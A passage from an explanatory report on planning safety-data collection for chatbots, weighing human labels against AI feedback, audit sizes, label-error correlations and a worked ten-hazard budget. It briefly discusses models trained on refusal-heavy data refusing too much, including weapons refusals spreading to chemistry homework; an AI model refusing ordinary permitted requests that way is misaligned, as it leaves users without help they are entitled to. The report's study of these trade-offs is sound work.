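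| Second model | Label | Short definition | Detailed definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Harassment, intent | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Harassment, content | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Non-violent crime, intent | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | Hate speech, content | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Harassment, content | 66.2 | 6.8 |

The paper's headline figure, a 57-fold reduction, comes from the first row. Most of the other reductions were much smaller. The detailed definitions also exclude many borderline cases, such as insults aimed at the AI, so the models probably flagged fewer conversations, which alone would reduce disagreement between them.

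People did less well with the same long documents. On 392 test prompts, three human raters disagreed about non-violent crime 30.1% of the time, compared with 8.4% for three models. For harassment, the figures were 4.3% and 3.8%, a difference of only about two prompts. Some raters filed a prompt under a neighbouring category instead of judging each category separately. Others flagged alarming language that the rules excluded, such as a death threat with no identifiable target.

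These results measure consistency, and three models can consistently apply a bad rule. But they suggest that a developer with a very long policy should let models apply it and ask people to decide the cases it doesn't settle.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: a small human core

Liu and colleagues used human labels to guide model labelling of a larger dataset. They started with 40 million comparisons from public datasets, many with unreliable labels, and kept 26 million to train the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models.

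In the first stage, people checked a varied set of pairs under strict guidelines, using search engines and other models where necessary. The researchers trained a reward model on model-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. For each pair the reward model got wrong, the system fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Several language models, given similar human-checked examples, then labelled those pairs. After eight rounds, this stage had covered about a million pairs.

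The second stage used no human labelling. The best reward model so far checked the existing label on each remaining pair, and language models relabelled the pairs where it disagreed. The researchers also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs. They kept a pair's original label only if this model agreed with it and either the language models or the best reward model did too.

Fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs, or at most about 2%, went through full human checking. The true number may be much lower, because the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 human labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

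In tests on an early 16-million-pair version, adding 12 million pairs with their original labels brought almost no gain. The next table shows average scores on reward-model tests during the first stage. "Reversed labels" means the researchers also added pairs that had failed the checks, with the preferred answer switched.

| Round | Original labels | Models only | Models only, plus reversed labels | Human-guided | Human-guided, plus reversed labels |
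|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

By the eighth round, human guidance added 4.8 points without reversed labels and 8.5 points with them. Reversing labels helped only when people had guided the checks, presumably because models without guidance too often reversed correct labels.

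The quality of the human work also mattered. Raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting reward model by 0.4 points. Raters who also had search engines, other models and guidelines for each pair improved it by 3.2 points. A developer that replaces most of its human labels with AI feedback should therefore spend more on each one that remains.

Some evidence suggests that this works for safety. On a test of picking the most harmless of several answers, the new 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.8%, while its same-sized predecessor scored 56.8%. However, GPT-4 rated the answers in that test, with people checking quality, so the score partly measures agreement with GPT-4. Also, about three-quarters of the training pairs were objective, unlike many safety judgements.

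Liu and colleagues include a sample budget of $50,000, but the items in it cost more than that. The 50,000 human labels at 50 cents each and 500,000 human-guided model labels at 5 cents each already cost $50,000. The budget also includes several million automatic checks at 1 cent each, and three million of those would cost another $30,000.

### Sending the hard items to people

A developer can also let a model label everything and have people redo the items it probably got wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) trains a reward model on a general-purpose model's labels, uses the reward model's scores to find likely mistakes, and sends those to people. After several rounds, the labels were about as good as fully human ones, with less than half the usual human work.

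*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) also reports success, from work at Google DeepMind on checking facts in AI answers. Combining AI and human ratings based on the AI's confidence gave better results than using either alone.

On a wider range of tasks, the gains have been small. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgments beat AI alone by 0.4 percentage points. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, so even routing every item perfectly between them could have gained at most 8.9 points.

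The largest test so far covers 3,957 safety-related items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and attempts at deception. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters and took the most common answer from three people on each item. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and the three-person groups on 62.5%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items, so a router that always sent each item to whichever of the two would get it right would have reached 78.0%.

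The researchers tested routing on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, routing averaged 0.3 points worse than using the better single source throughout. One rule, which compared the rater's confidence with the model's, used the human answer on 30–40% of items. It saves no labelling, because it needs a human answer to every item before it can choose. The researchers deliberately picked tasks that models find hard, so routing may work better on ordinary safety labels.

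Even successful routing may not be worth much if the model's mistakes are random. Suppose a model labels 100,000 comparisons with a 10% error rate, and people relabel the hardest 10,000, lowering that group's error rate by ten percentage points. The overall error rate falls to 9%. This improvement is worth the same as adding about 5,000 model labels, by the formula for noisy labels given earlier, and those would cost almost nothing. The human labels cost $60,000 at $6 each, which is worth paying only if they correct mistakes that more model labels would repeat.

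### Blind spots and shared errors

The most obvious objection to AI feedback is that the new model learns the labelling model's mistakes. If the labelling model doesn't recognise a coded threat, it will mark answers that help with the threat as harmless, and adding more of its labels will only repeat the mistake. In their deception tasks, Shi and colleagues found relatively many cases where people were right and the model was wrong. Two quite different routing methods missed many of the same cases.

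Replacing the model with human raters doesn't remove blind spots, because people have them too, as Cisco's raters showed. Human-checked examples can correct some of a model labeller's mistakes. In the Skywork project, model labels matched the human-checked ones on 63% of subjective pairs without human guidance and on 84% with guidance and similar examples. Those examples can only help with types of mistake that someone has already found, so people still need to label some items chosen at random.

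Some mistakes are easy to spot by reading examples. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated Anthropic's method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and about 5,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o. The attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%, but helpfulness scores fell by 9.8%, and some answers ended by repeating a polite farewell over and over. Zhang traced the repetition to repeated emojis in many of the rewritten answers used for training. By the earlier 3/p rule, reading 60 random examples is usually enough to find a fault that affects 5% of the dataset.

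Another objection is that a second model is a poor check on the first, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people and models. If two judges each have an error rate of e and their errors have a correlation of φ, the chance that both are wrong is

e² + φ × e × (1 − e)

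If two labellers each get 10% of items wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of items. The correlation of 0.41 between a model's errors and a person's raises that to 4.7%, and the correlation of 0.60 between two models' errors raises it to 6.4%. On yes-or-no labels, a person would therefore catch 53% of a model's errors, while a second model would catch 36%. Shi and colleagues measured these correlations on difficult tasks, so the figures are only a rough guide.

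A varied panel of models doesn't remove the need for human labellers, since Sonnet and Gemini already come from different companies. Models from different companies may still be more useful than two from the same company, which is why Berlin and Swanda used several.

The human check also has to stay independent of the model. When Shi and colleagues showed groups of raters three possible answers from Sonnet, the groups correctly labelled 20.6% of the items Sonnet had got wrong, down from 36.7%. Jain and colleagues found that showing people an AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much, while showing them only search results and evidence led them to trust it more appropriately. Auditors should therefore label an item before they see the model's label.

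### Who decides what the rules say

AI feedback can also reduce the public's influence, because a few employees can write rules that replace the judgements of hundreds of raters. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and recommend that a wider group of stakeholders redevelop such principles. Vague principles make the problem worse, and Kundu and colleagues warn that a very short policy leaves important moral questions to a model whose reasoning people can't inspect.

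The usual reply is that ordinary raters rarely represented the public anyway, and that people can read and argue about a written policy much more easily than 100,000 labels. This is a good reply only if the developer publishes the policy. Cisco withheld its detailed definitions because they describe harmful behaviour and include examples of attacks.

A developer can still ask the public about the hardest rules. Having 100 randomly chosen people judge each of 200 disputed cases would take 20,000 judgements, or about $29,000 at the earlier price of $1.45 each. The developer can then write the results into the policy, where they affect every label the model produces. The same number of judgements spread over ordinary training data would have much less influence on the disputed cases.

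### How many human labels does a model labeller need?

Before trusting a model labeller, the developer needs to know how often people agree with it. If the true agreement rate is p, an estimate from n random items has a 95% margin of error of

E = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

With agreement of about 90% and a margin of two percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 864 labels. A developer who wants a separate estimate for each of 20 hazards needs about 17,300, which would cost about $104,000 at $6 each. The number depends heavily on the margin:

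| Expected agreement | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 246 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
| 90% | 138 | 864 | 3,457 |
| 95% | 73 | 456 | 1,825 |

With 20 hazards, on average one estimate will fall outside its margin by chance. To be 95% confident that all 20 estimates are within two points, the developer needs about 2,060 labels per hazard, or 41,000 in total.

When harm is rare, a useless labeller can still have high overall agreement, just as an unsafe chatbot can have high overall accuracy. The developer should therefore audit flagged and unflagged messages separately. Even if an audit of 864 unflagged messages finds no missed harm, the developer can conclude only that the labeller misses harm in fewer than about 0.35% of unflagged messages, which could still be about 3,500 in every million.

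Auditors' mistakes also affect the result. If auditors are wrong on 5% of yes-or-no labels, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, a perfect model will appear to agree with them only 95% of the time. An observed agreement of 90% then means that the model is right about 94% of the time. If auditors and the model make the same mistakes, the audit will make the model look more accurate than it is. Having experts settle disagreements helps with unrelated mistakes but not with shared ones, which never show up as disagreements.

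### Why human work moves to seeds, audits and tests

The size of an audit doesn't depend on how many labels the model produces. The audit's 17,300 human labels equal 17% of a collection of 100,000 model labels, but only 0.17% of a collection of 10 million. For a fine-tuning set of 2,400 examples, the full audit would need about seven times as many human labels as there are examples, so a developer with a set that small would do better to have people check all of it.

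For large collections, a human label is more useful outside the ordinary training data. It can serve as a seed example that guides many model labels. If Skywork's human-checked set had about 100,000 pairs, each one supported about 260 pairs in the final collection. A human label can also be used in an audit, where it helps show whether any of the model's labels can be trusted, or in a test of the finished chatbot, where it can reveal problems that both the rules and the labeller missed. The developer should keep these sets separate, because a labeller will seem more accurate than it is on examples that were already in its instructions.

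Bai and colleagues worried that AI feedback would make it easier to release models that people had barely observed. A developer that spends all the savings on more model labels runs that risk, so it should spend some of them on repeating the audit whenever the labeller or the policy changes. In the earlier example, a policy change required people to relabel 8,000 comparisons. With AI feedback, the model can relabel them, and people provide about 864 new audit labels for each hazard affected. If the change affects more than nine hazards, the audit takes more human labels than redoing the comparisons by hand.

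## A worked collection budget

A developer can use data-mining methods to plan a safety data collection, but the methods need some changes first because researchers designed most of them for classifiers that make one kind of mistake and learn from labels that all cost the same.

### Testing the assumptions against safety data

| Assumption | Does it hold for safety data? | What breaks if not | Repair |
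|---|---|---|---|
| Examples are random draws from a fixed population | No. Attackers choose their prompts, and each new model gives new answers | Failure rates in the collection differ from those in use | Keep a separate random test set, and record how each item was chosen |
| Labels are reliable | Partly, depending on the hazard and the policy | Slips raise the number of labels needed, and shared mistakes teach the wrong rule | Budget for usable labels, and mix in items with known answers |
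| One number measures error | No. Violations can fall while false refusals rise | A batch can look like an improvement and make the chatbot less useful | Fit two curves for each hazard |
| The developer knows what an error costs | Rarely, and least of all for severe harm | The best number of labels has no definite value | Choose a figure openly, then try others |
| The learning curve is smooth | Roughly, when averaged over several training runs | Buying stops at a chance dip or a temporary plateau | Repeat the runs, and refit the curve after each batch |
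| Every label costs the same | No. Experts charge many times more | Money goes where it achieves little | Rank purchases by improvement per dollar |

The mix of examples matters most when a collection contains far more refusals than the chatbot should give. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes training data in which 60% of answers decline to help, when only 5% should do so in use. A model trained on that data will likely refuse too much. Weiss and Provost correct a classifier for an altered mix, but their correction needs a good estimate of the natural mix, which is hard to get for a rare hazard. They also mention that some practitioners leave the bias in on purpose because missing the rare class is the worse mistake. A developer might reasonably leave it in when the hazard is weapons, but not when it is insults.

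Dropping any point that does not differ from the previous one with 90% confidence can partly smooth an uneven learning curve. When Weiss and Tian tried this on a census dataset, it removed all but one of the dips.

Even a smooth curve can give a poor forecast of how many labels are needed. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) used four formulas, fitted to results from 600,000 images, to forecast how many images a classifier would need to reach 67% accuracy. It needed 900,000. The formulas' accuracy predictions were off by only 1 to 6 percentage points, but their forecasts of the number of images were off by 120,000 to 310,000. The researchers advise planning for up to five rounds of collection.

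Small pilots give only a rough forecast of how much data a developer will need. *Data Budgeting for Machine Learning* (2022) used pilot data to predict how many times larger the full dataset should be. Its method picked the right size band in 39.2% of cases, and the right band or a neighbouring one in 75%. A developer should therefore use a forecast to decide on the next batch rather than to contract for the whole collection.

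### An imagined developer with ten hazards

Suppose a developer has $500,000 to spend on human safety data that covers ten hazards for a chatbot. Every figure for this developer is illustrative, including the prices, error rates and losses. One hazard, weapons, needs expert raters. Five others are serious but don't need experts, and fraud represents them in this example. The remaining four are milder, and insults represent them.

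| Illustrative input, per hazard | Weapons | Fraud | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a usable comparison | $30 | $6 | $6 |
| Harmful requests over the model's life | 400 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Loss per violation | $10,000 | $5 | $1 |
| **Value of one point off the violation rate** | **$40,000** | **$10,000** | **$2,000** |
| Borderline requests over the model's life | 50,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
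| Loss per false refusal | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| **Value of one point off the false refusal rate** | **$500** | **$4,000** | **$2,000** |

For example, one percentage point of 200,000 fraud requests is 2,000 violations, which cost $10,000 at $5 each.

The developer buys comparisons because its chatbot already follows instructions and writes good answers. A developer starting from a raw pretrained model would also need demonstrations. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) found that demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, and that as the budget grew, it was usually better to make a larger share of the examples comparisons. On three of their four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

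The exact split seems to matter less than that result suggests. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* that, on most tasks, 55–75% of the range of possible splits came within 10% of the best performance. They recommend trying five splits on a small model and choosing the middle of the range that works well. Both teams tested mathematics, summarising, helpfulness and instruction-following, so a developer should repeat the trial on safety prompts.

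### Policy, tests and pilot

The developer starts with the policy, because every later label depends on it. For *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020) collected advice from more than 30 experienced project managers at Bloomberg. They recommend testing the guidelines in a short pilot before the main work. Later changes that contradict the old rules need everyone's approval, since existing labels will have to be redone or discarded. They also recommend that at least 5% of items have known answers, to check the raters. The prices above include those items.

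Next, the developer sets aside its test data before anyone can train on it. The random test set has 3,000 ordinary conversations. If raters find no failures in them, the overall failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. But a random 3,000 of the chatbot's expected 200 million lifetime conversations will include about three fraud requests and almost certainly none about weapons. The developer therefore also holds back 1,000 harmful and 1,000 borderline prompts for each hazard. A model labeller grades the chatbot's answers to these for less than a cent each, so testing a new version costs under $200.

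The audit set measures how far that labeller can be trusted. With 400 human labels per hazard and about 90% agreement, the margin of error is three percentage points. Smaller audit sets save money, but Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets and found that the samples used to estimate labelling errors tended to be too small for sound conclusions.

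The pilot has 800 comparisons per hazard, half on harmful requests and half on borderline ones, for a total of 8,000. In one early experiment, reward models trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A total of 8,000 leaves room to also train on subsets of 3,000, 4,000 and 6,000 while staying above that level.

| Illustrative item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, guidelines and software | Lump sum | $40,000 |
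| Random test set | 3,000 × $6 | $18,000 |
| Audit set | 3,600 × $6 + 400 × $30 | $33,600 |
| Pilot | 7,200 × $6 + 800 × $30 | $67,200 |
| **Total** | | **$158,800** |

Nearly a third of the budget is spent before the first large batch, but the pilot comparisons stay in the training set.

### Twenty curves from a few training runs

Ten hazards with two error rates each need 20 learning curves. In *Slice Tuner*, Tae and Whang (2020) faced the same problem with groups, or "slices", of images and customer records. Varying the amount of data in one slice at a time would have taken about 500 training runs. Tae and Whang instead took the same percentage of every slice, trained one model on the combined data and tested it on each slice separately. This took about 50 runs and gave similar results.

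For the imagined developer, four dataset sizes with five repeats each make 20 runs. Wang and colleagues put the cost of training at no more than $0.0003 per example for models of up to 8 billion parameters, so 20 runs on 8,000 comparisons would cost less than $50. The developer can afford to repeat runs until the curves stabilize. Wang and colleagues also found that performance below 5,000 examples was noisy and sometimes got worse with more data, so points in that range deserve less weight.

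Suppose the fitted curves for weapons, in percent, are

violations = 1 + 226.3/√n

false refusals = 10 + 282.8/√n

where n is the number of weapons comparisons. Each doubling then removes 29% of the error above the floor. The example uses the same shape for every hazard, with different floors and starting points.

### The stopping rule

Let ΔV and ΔF be the forecast falls in the violation rate and false refusal rate for hazard h, in percentage points, if the developer buys a batch of k comparisons at price p. Let a and b be the values of one point of each. The developer always buys the batch with the highest return per dollar, and stops when

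**max over h of (a × ΔV + b × ΔF) / (k × p) ≤ 1**

or when the next batch would eat into the reserve. If a batch would increase false refusals, ΔF is negative, and the batch may not be worth having even for free.

Here are two successive batches for two of the hazards:

| Hazard | Comparisons | Violations | False refusals | Value | Price | Return per dollar | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
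| Weapons | 800 to 1,600 | 9.00% to 6.66% | 20.00% to 17.07% | $95,100 | $24,000 | 4.0 | Buy |
| Weapons | 1,600 to 3,200 | 6.66% to 5.00% | 17.07% to 15.00% | $67,400 | $48,000 | 1.4 | Buy |
| Insults | 800 to 1,600 | 5.00% to 3.83% | 12.00% to 10.24% | $5,900 | $4,800 | 1.2 | Buy |
| Insults | 1,600 to 3,200 | 3.83% to 3.00% | 10.24% to 9.00% | $4,100 | $9,600 | 0.4 | Stop |

The second weapons batch is worth 1.66 × $40,000 + 2.07 × $500, or about $67,400. The second insults batch is worth 0.83 × $2,000 + 1.24 × $2,000, or about $4,100, which is less than half its price. Buying therefore continues only for weapons, even though weapons comparisons cost five times as much as insults comparisons.

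A third weapons batch would cost $96,000 and return 50 cents per dollar, so the developer stops at two. In the fraud group, violations and false refusals both start six points above their floors. The first three fraud batches return $5.10, $1.80 and 60 cents per dollar, so the developer buys two. In order of return, the developer spends first on the five hazards in the fraud group, then on weapons, then on the fraud group again, then on weapons again, and finally on the insults group. The batches cost $163,200 in total.

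Moving money in this way helped in Tae and Whang's experiments. On one image dataset, buying equal amounts of data for every slice took 15–100% more budget to reach the same average loss. They also found that buying a lot of data for one slice could change the error on others, so they refitted the curves whenever the balance between slices had shifted far enough. The same could easily happen with safety data. For instance, training on thousands of weapons refusals could make the chatbot more likely to refuse chemistry homework questions.

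A single before-and-after test is too imprecise to judge a batch by. With 1,000 prompts per test, the margin of error on the fall from 9.00% to 6.66% is about 2.4 percentage points, which is about as large as the fall. Using the same prompts in both tests narrows the margin, and so does fitting the curve through many runs.

A single best-fitting curve also tends to be too optimistic. In simulations in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022), buyers who extrapolated one power law missed their accuracy target more than 30% of the time in 15 of 18 settings. The paper's method resamples the pilot results, fits a curve to each resample and plans for the whole range of estimates. It missed less than 10% of the time in 12 of the 18 settings, usually at a somewhat higher cost. The imagined developer can do the same by averaging ΔV and ΔF over many resampled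 curves.

### Does published guidance support doubling?

Klie and colleagues recommend collecting labels in batches and enlarging the batches once the process is stable. OpenAI expects each doubling of the data to bring a similar improvement, and suggests estimating that improvement by training on half the data and then on all of it. This forecast is more optimistic than the curves above, in which each doubling brings 71% of the previous doubling's improvement, but it leads to the same purchases in this example.

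Weiss and Tian's simulated buyers usually did better with equal batches when computing was free, but they found out that a batch was a mistake only after paying for it. Forecasting the return before buying removes much of that risk. When a full batch narrowly fails the test, the developer should also repeat the calculation for half a batch.

### Red-teaming and the reserve

Learning curves are little help with rare failures, so the developer sets aside $60,000 for red-teaming and allocates it among hazards according to yield. Each hazard first gets a 40-hour trial, at $30 an hour, or $120 for weapons experts. The trials cost $15,600 in total.

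Suppose the fraud trial finds eight new types of failure, at $150 each, and the insults trial finds two, at $600 each. If an average type would otherwise occur 1,000 times over the model's life, finding and fixing it is worth $5,000 for fraud and $1,000 for insults. Both searches are worth continuing, but fraud should get the next hours. The insults search should stop once 40 hours turn up only one new type, because that type costs $1,200 to find, more than it is worth. For weapons, preventing a single violation is worth $10,000, so one find in 80 hours, at $9,600, just covers its cost.

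After the red-teaming, the developer has $118,000 left and keeps it for the next model, whose answers will differ from the ones raters have compared. Repeating the audit and the pilot would cost $100,800. The developer has set a minimum reserve of $50,000, enough to repeat the audit and buy a few new comparisons.

### Changing the price and the value of a severe failure

The next table shows what happens if labels cost twice as much, or if the developer assigns a loss of $2,500 or $40,000 to a weapons violation instead of $10,000. The red-team budget stays fixed to keep the comparison simple, and the developer buys only whole batches.

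| Spending | Original inputs | Label prices doubled | Severe loss $2,500 | Severe loss $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, tests, audit and pilot | $158,800 | $277,600 | $158,800 | $158,800 |
| Weapons batches | $72,000 | $48,000 | $24,000 | $168,000 |
| Fraud group batches | $72,000 | $48,000 | $72,000 | $62,400 |
| Insults group batches | $19,200 | $0 | $19,200 | $0 |
| Red-teaming | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
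| Reserve | $118,000 | $66,400 | $166,000 | $50,800 |

Doubling the price halves the training set, from 25,600 comparisons to 12,800 including the pilot. When α is 0.5, the formula for the best number of labels predicts a fall of only about 37%. The fall is larger here because the developer must either double the dataset at each step or stop. At the new price, a second fraud batch would return only 91 cents per dollar, so it isn't worth buying, but half a batch would cost $9,600 and bring an improvement worth about $10,900. The reserve is large enough for one such half batch.

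Raising the severe loss to $40,000 per violation moves money between hazards. A third weapons batch then returns $1.96 per dollar, compared with $1.80 for the second fraud batch. The budget can't cover everything that passes the test, so the insults group gets nothing beyond its pilot and one hazard in the fraud group loses its second batch. The developer also has eight times as many comparisons on weapons as on insults, which makes it more important to check whether refusals have spread to other subjects.

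### Why the value of a severe failure is a policy judgement

According to the weapons curve, a third batch would cut violations by 1.17 percentage points. This forecast is the same whether a violation costs $2,500 or $40,000. Collecting more comparisons would make it more precise but wouldn't measure how much the harm matters.

The $10,000 figure per violation could come from assuming that one violation in 10,000 leads to a disaster and that the disaster costs $100 million. Test results don't provide the probability or the cost. The probability depends on who is asking, what else they can find and what they can do with the answer. The cost depends on how the developer values deaths and injuries, mostly among people who never used the chatbot and had no say in the budget.

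Mahmood and colleagues let users of their method set this figure. In their example, a start-up loses $1 million in expected profit if its object detector for self-driving cars misses an accuracy target. A company can estimate its lost profit from a business plan, but harm to strangers may barely reduce its profits.

A developer who sets a target violation rate instead of a price still has to judge how much it would pay to avoid missing the target. Suppose the developer accepts a 10% chance of missing it, and another 1,000 weapons comparisons, costing $30,000, would cut that chance to 8%. If the developer doesn't buy them, it implicitly values avoiding a missed target at less than $30,000 / 0.02, or $1.5 million.

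It is easier to work backwards from the decision. The third weapons batch breaks even when one percentage point of violations is worth about $81,400, which is four violations at roughly $20,400 each. The developer's leadership then has to decide only whether preventing one such violation is worth more than that. Weiss and Tian similarly advise trying several cost estimates and settling on one only if they lead to different decisions. Here they do. At $15,000 per violation the developer should stop, while at $25,000 another 1,600 weapons comparisons would return about $1.54 per dollar. (The full batch of 3,200 would also be worth its price, but paying for it would eat into the minimum reserve.)

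Someone who is not responsible for keeping the labelling budget down should set the loss figure before the pilot results arrive. Otherwise the team can easily pick a loss that justifies whatever it had already planned to spend.
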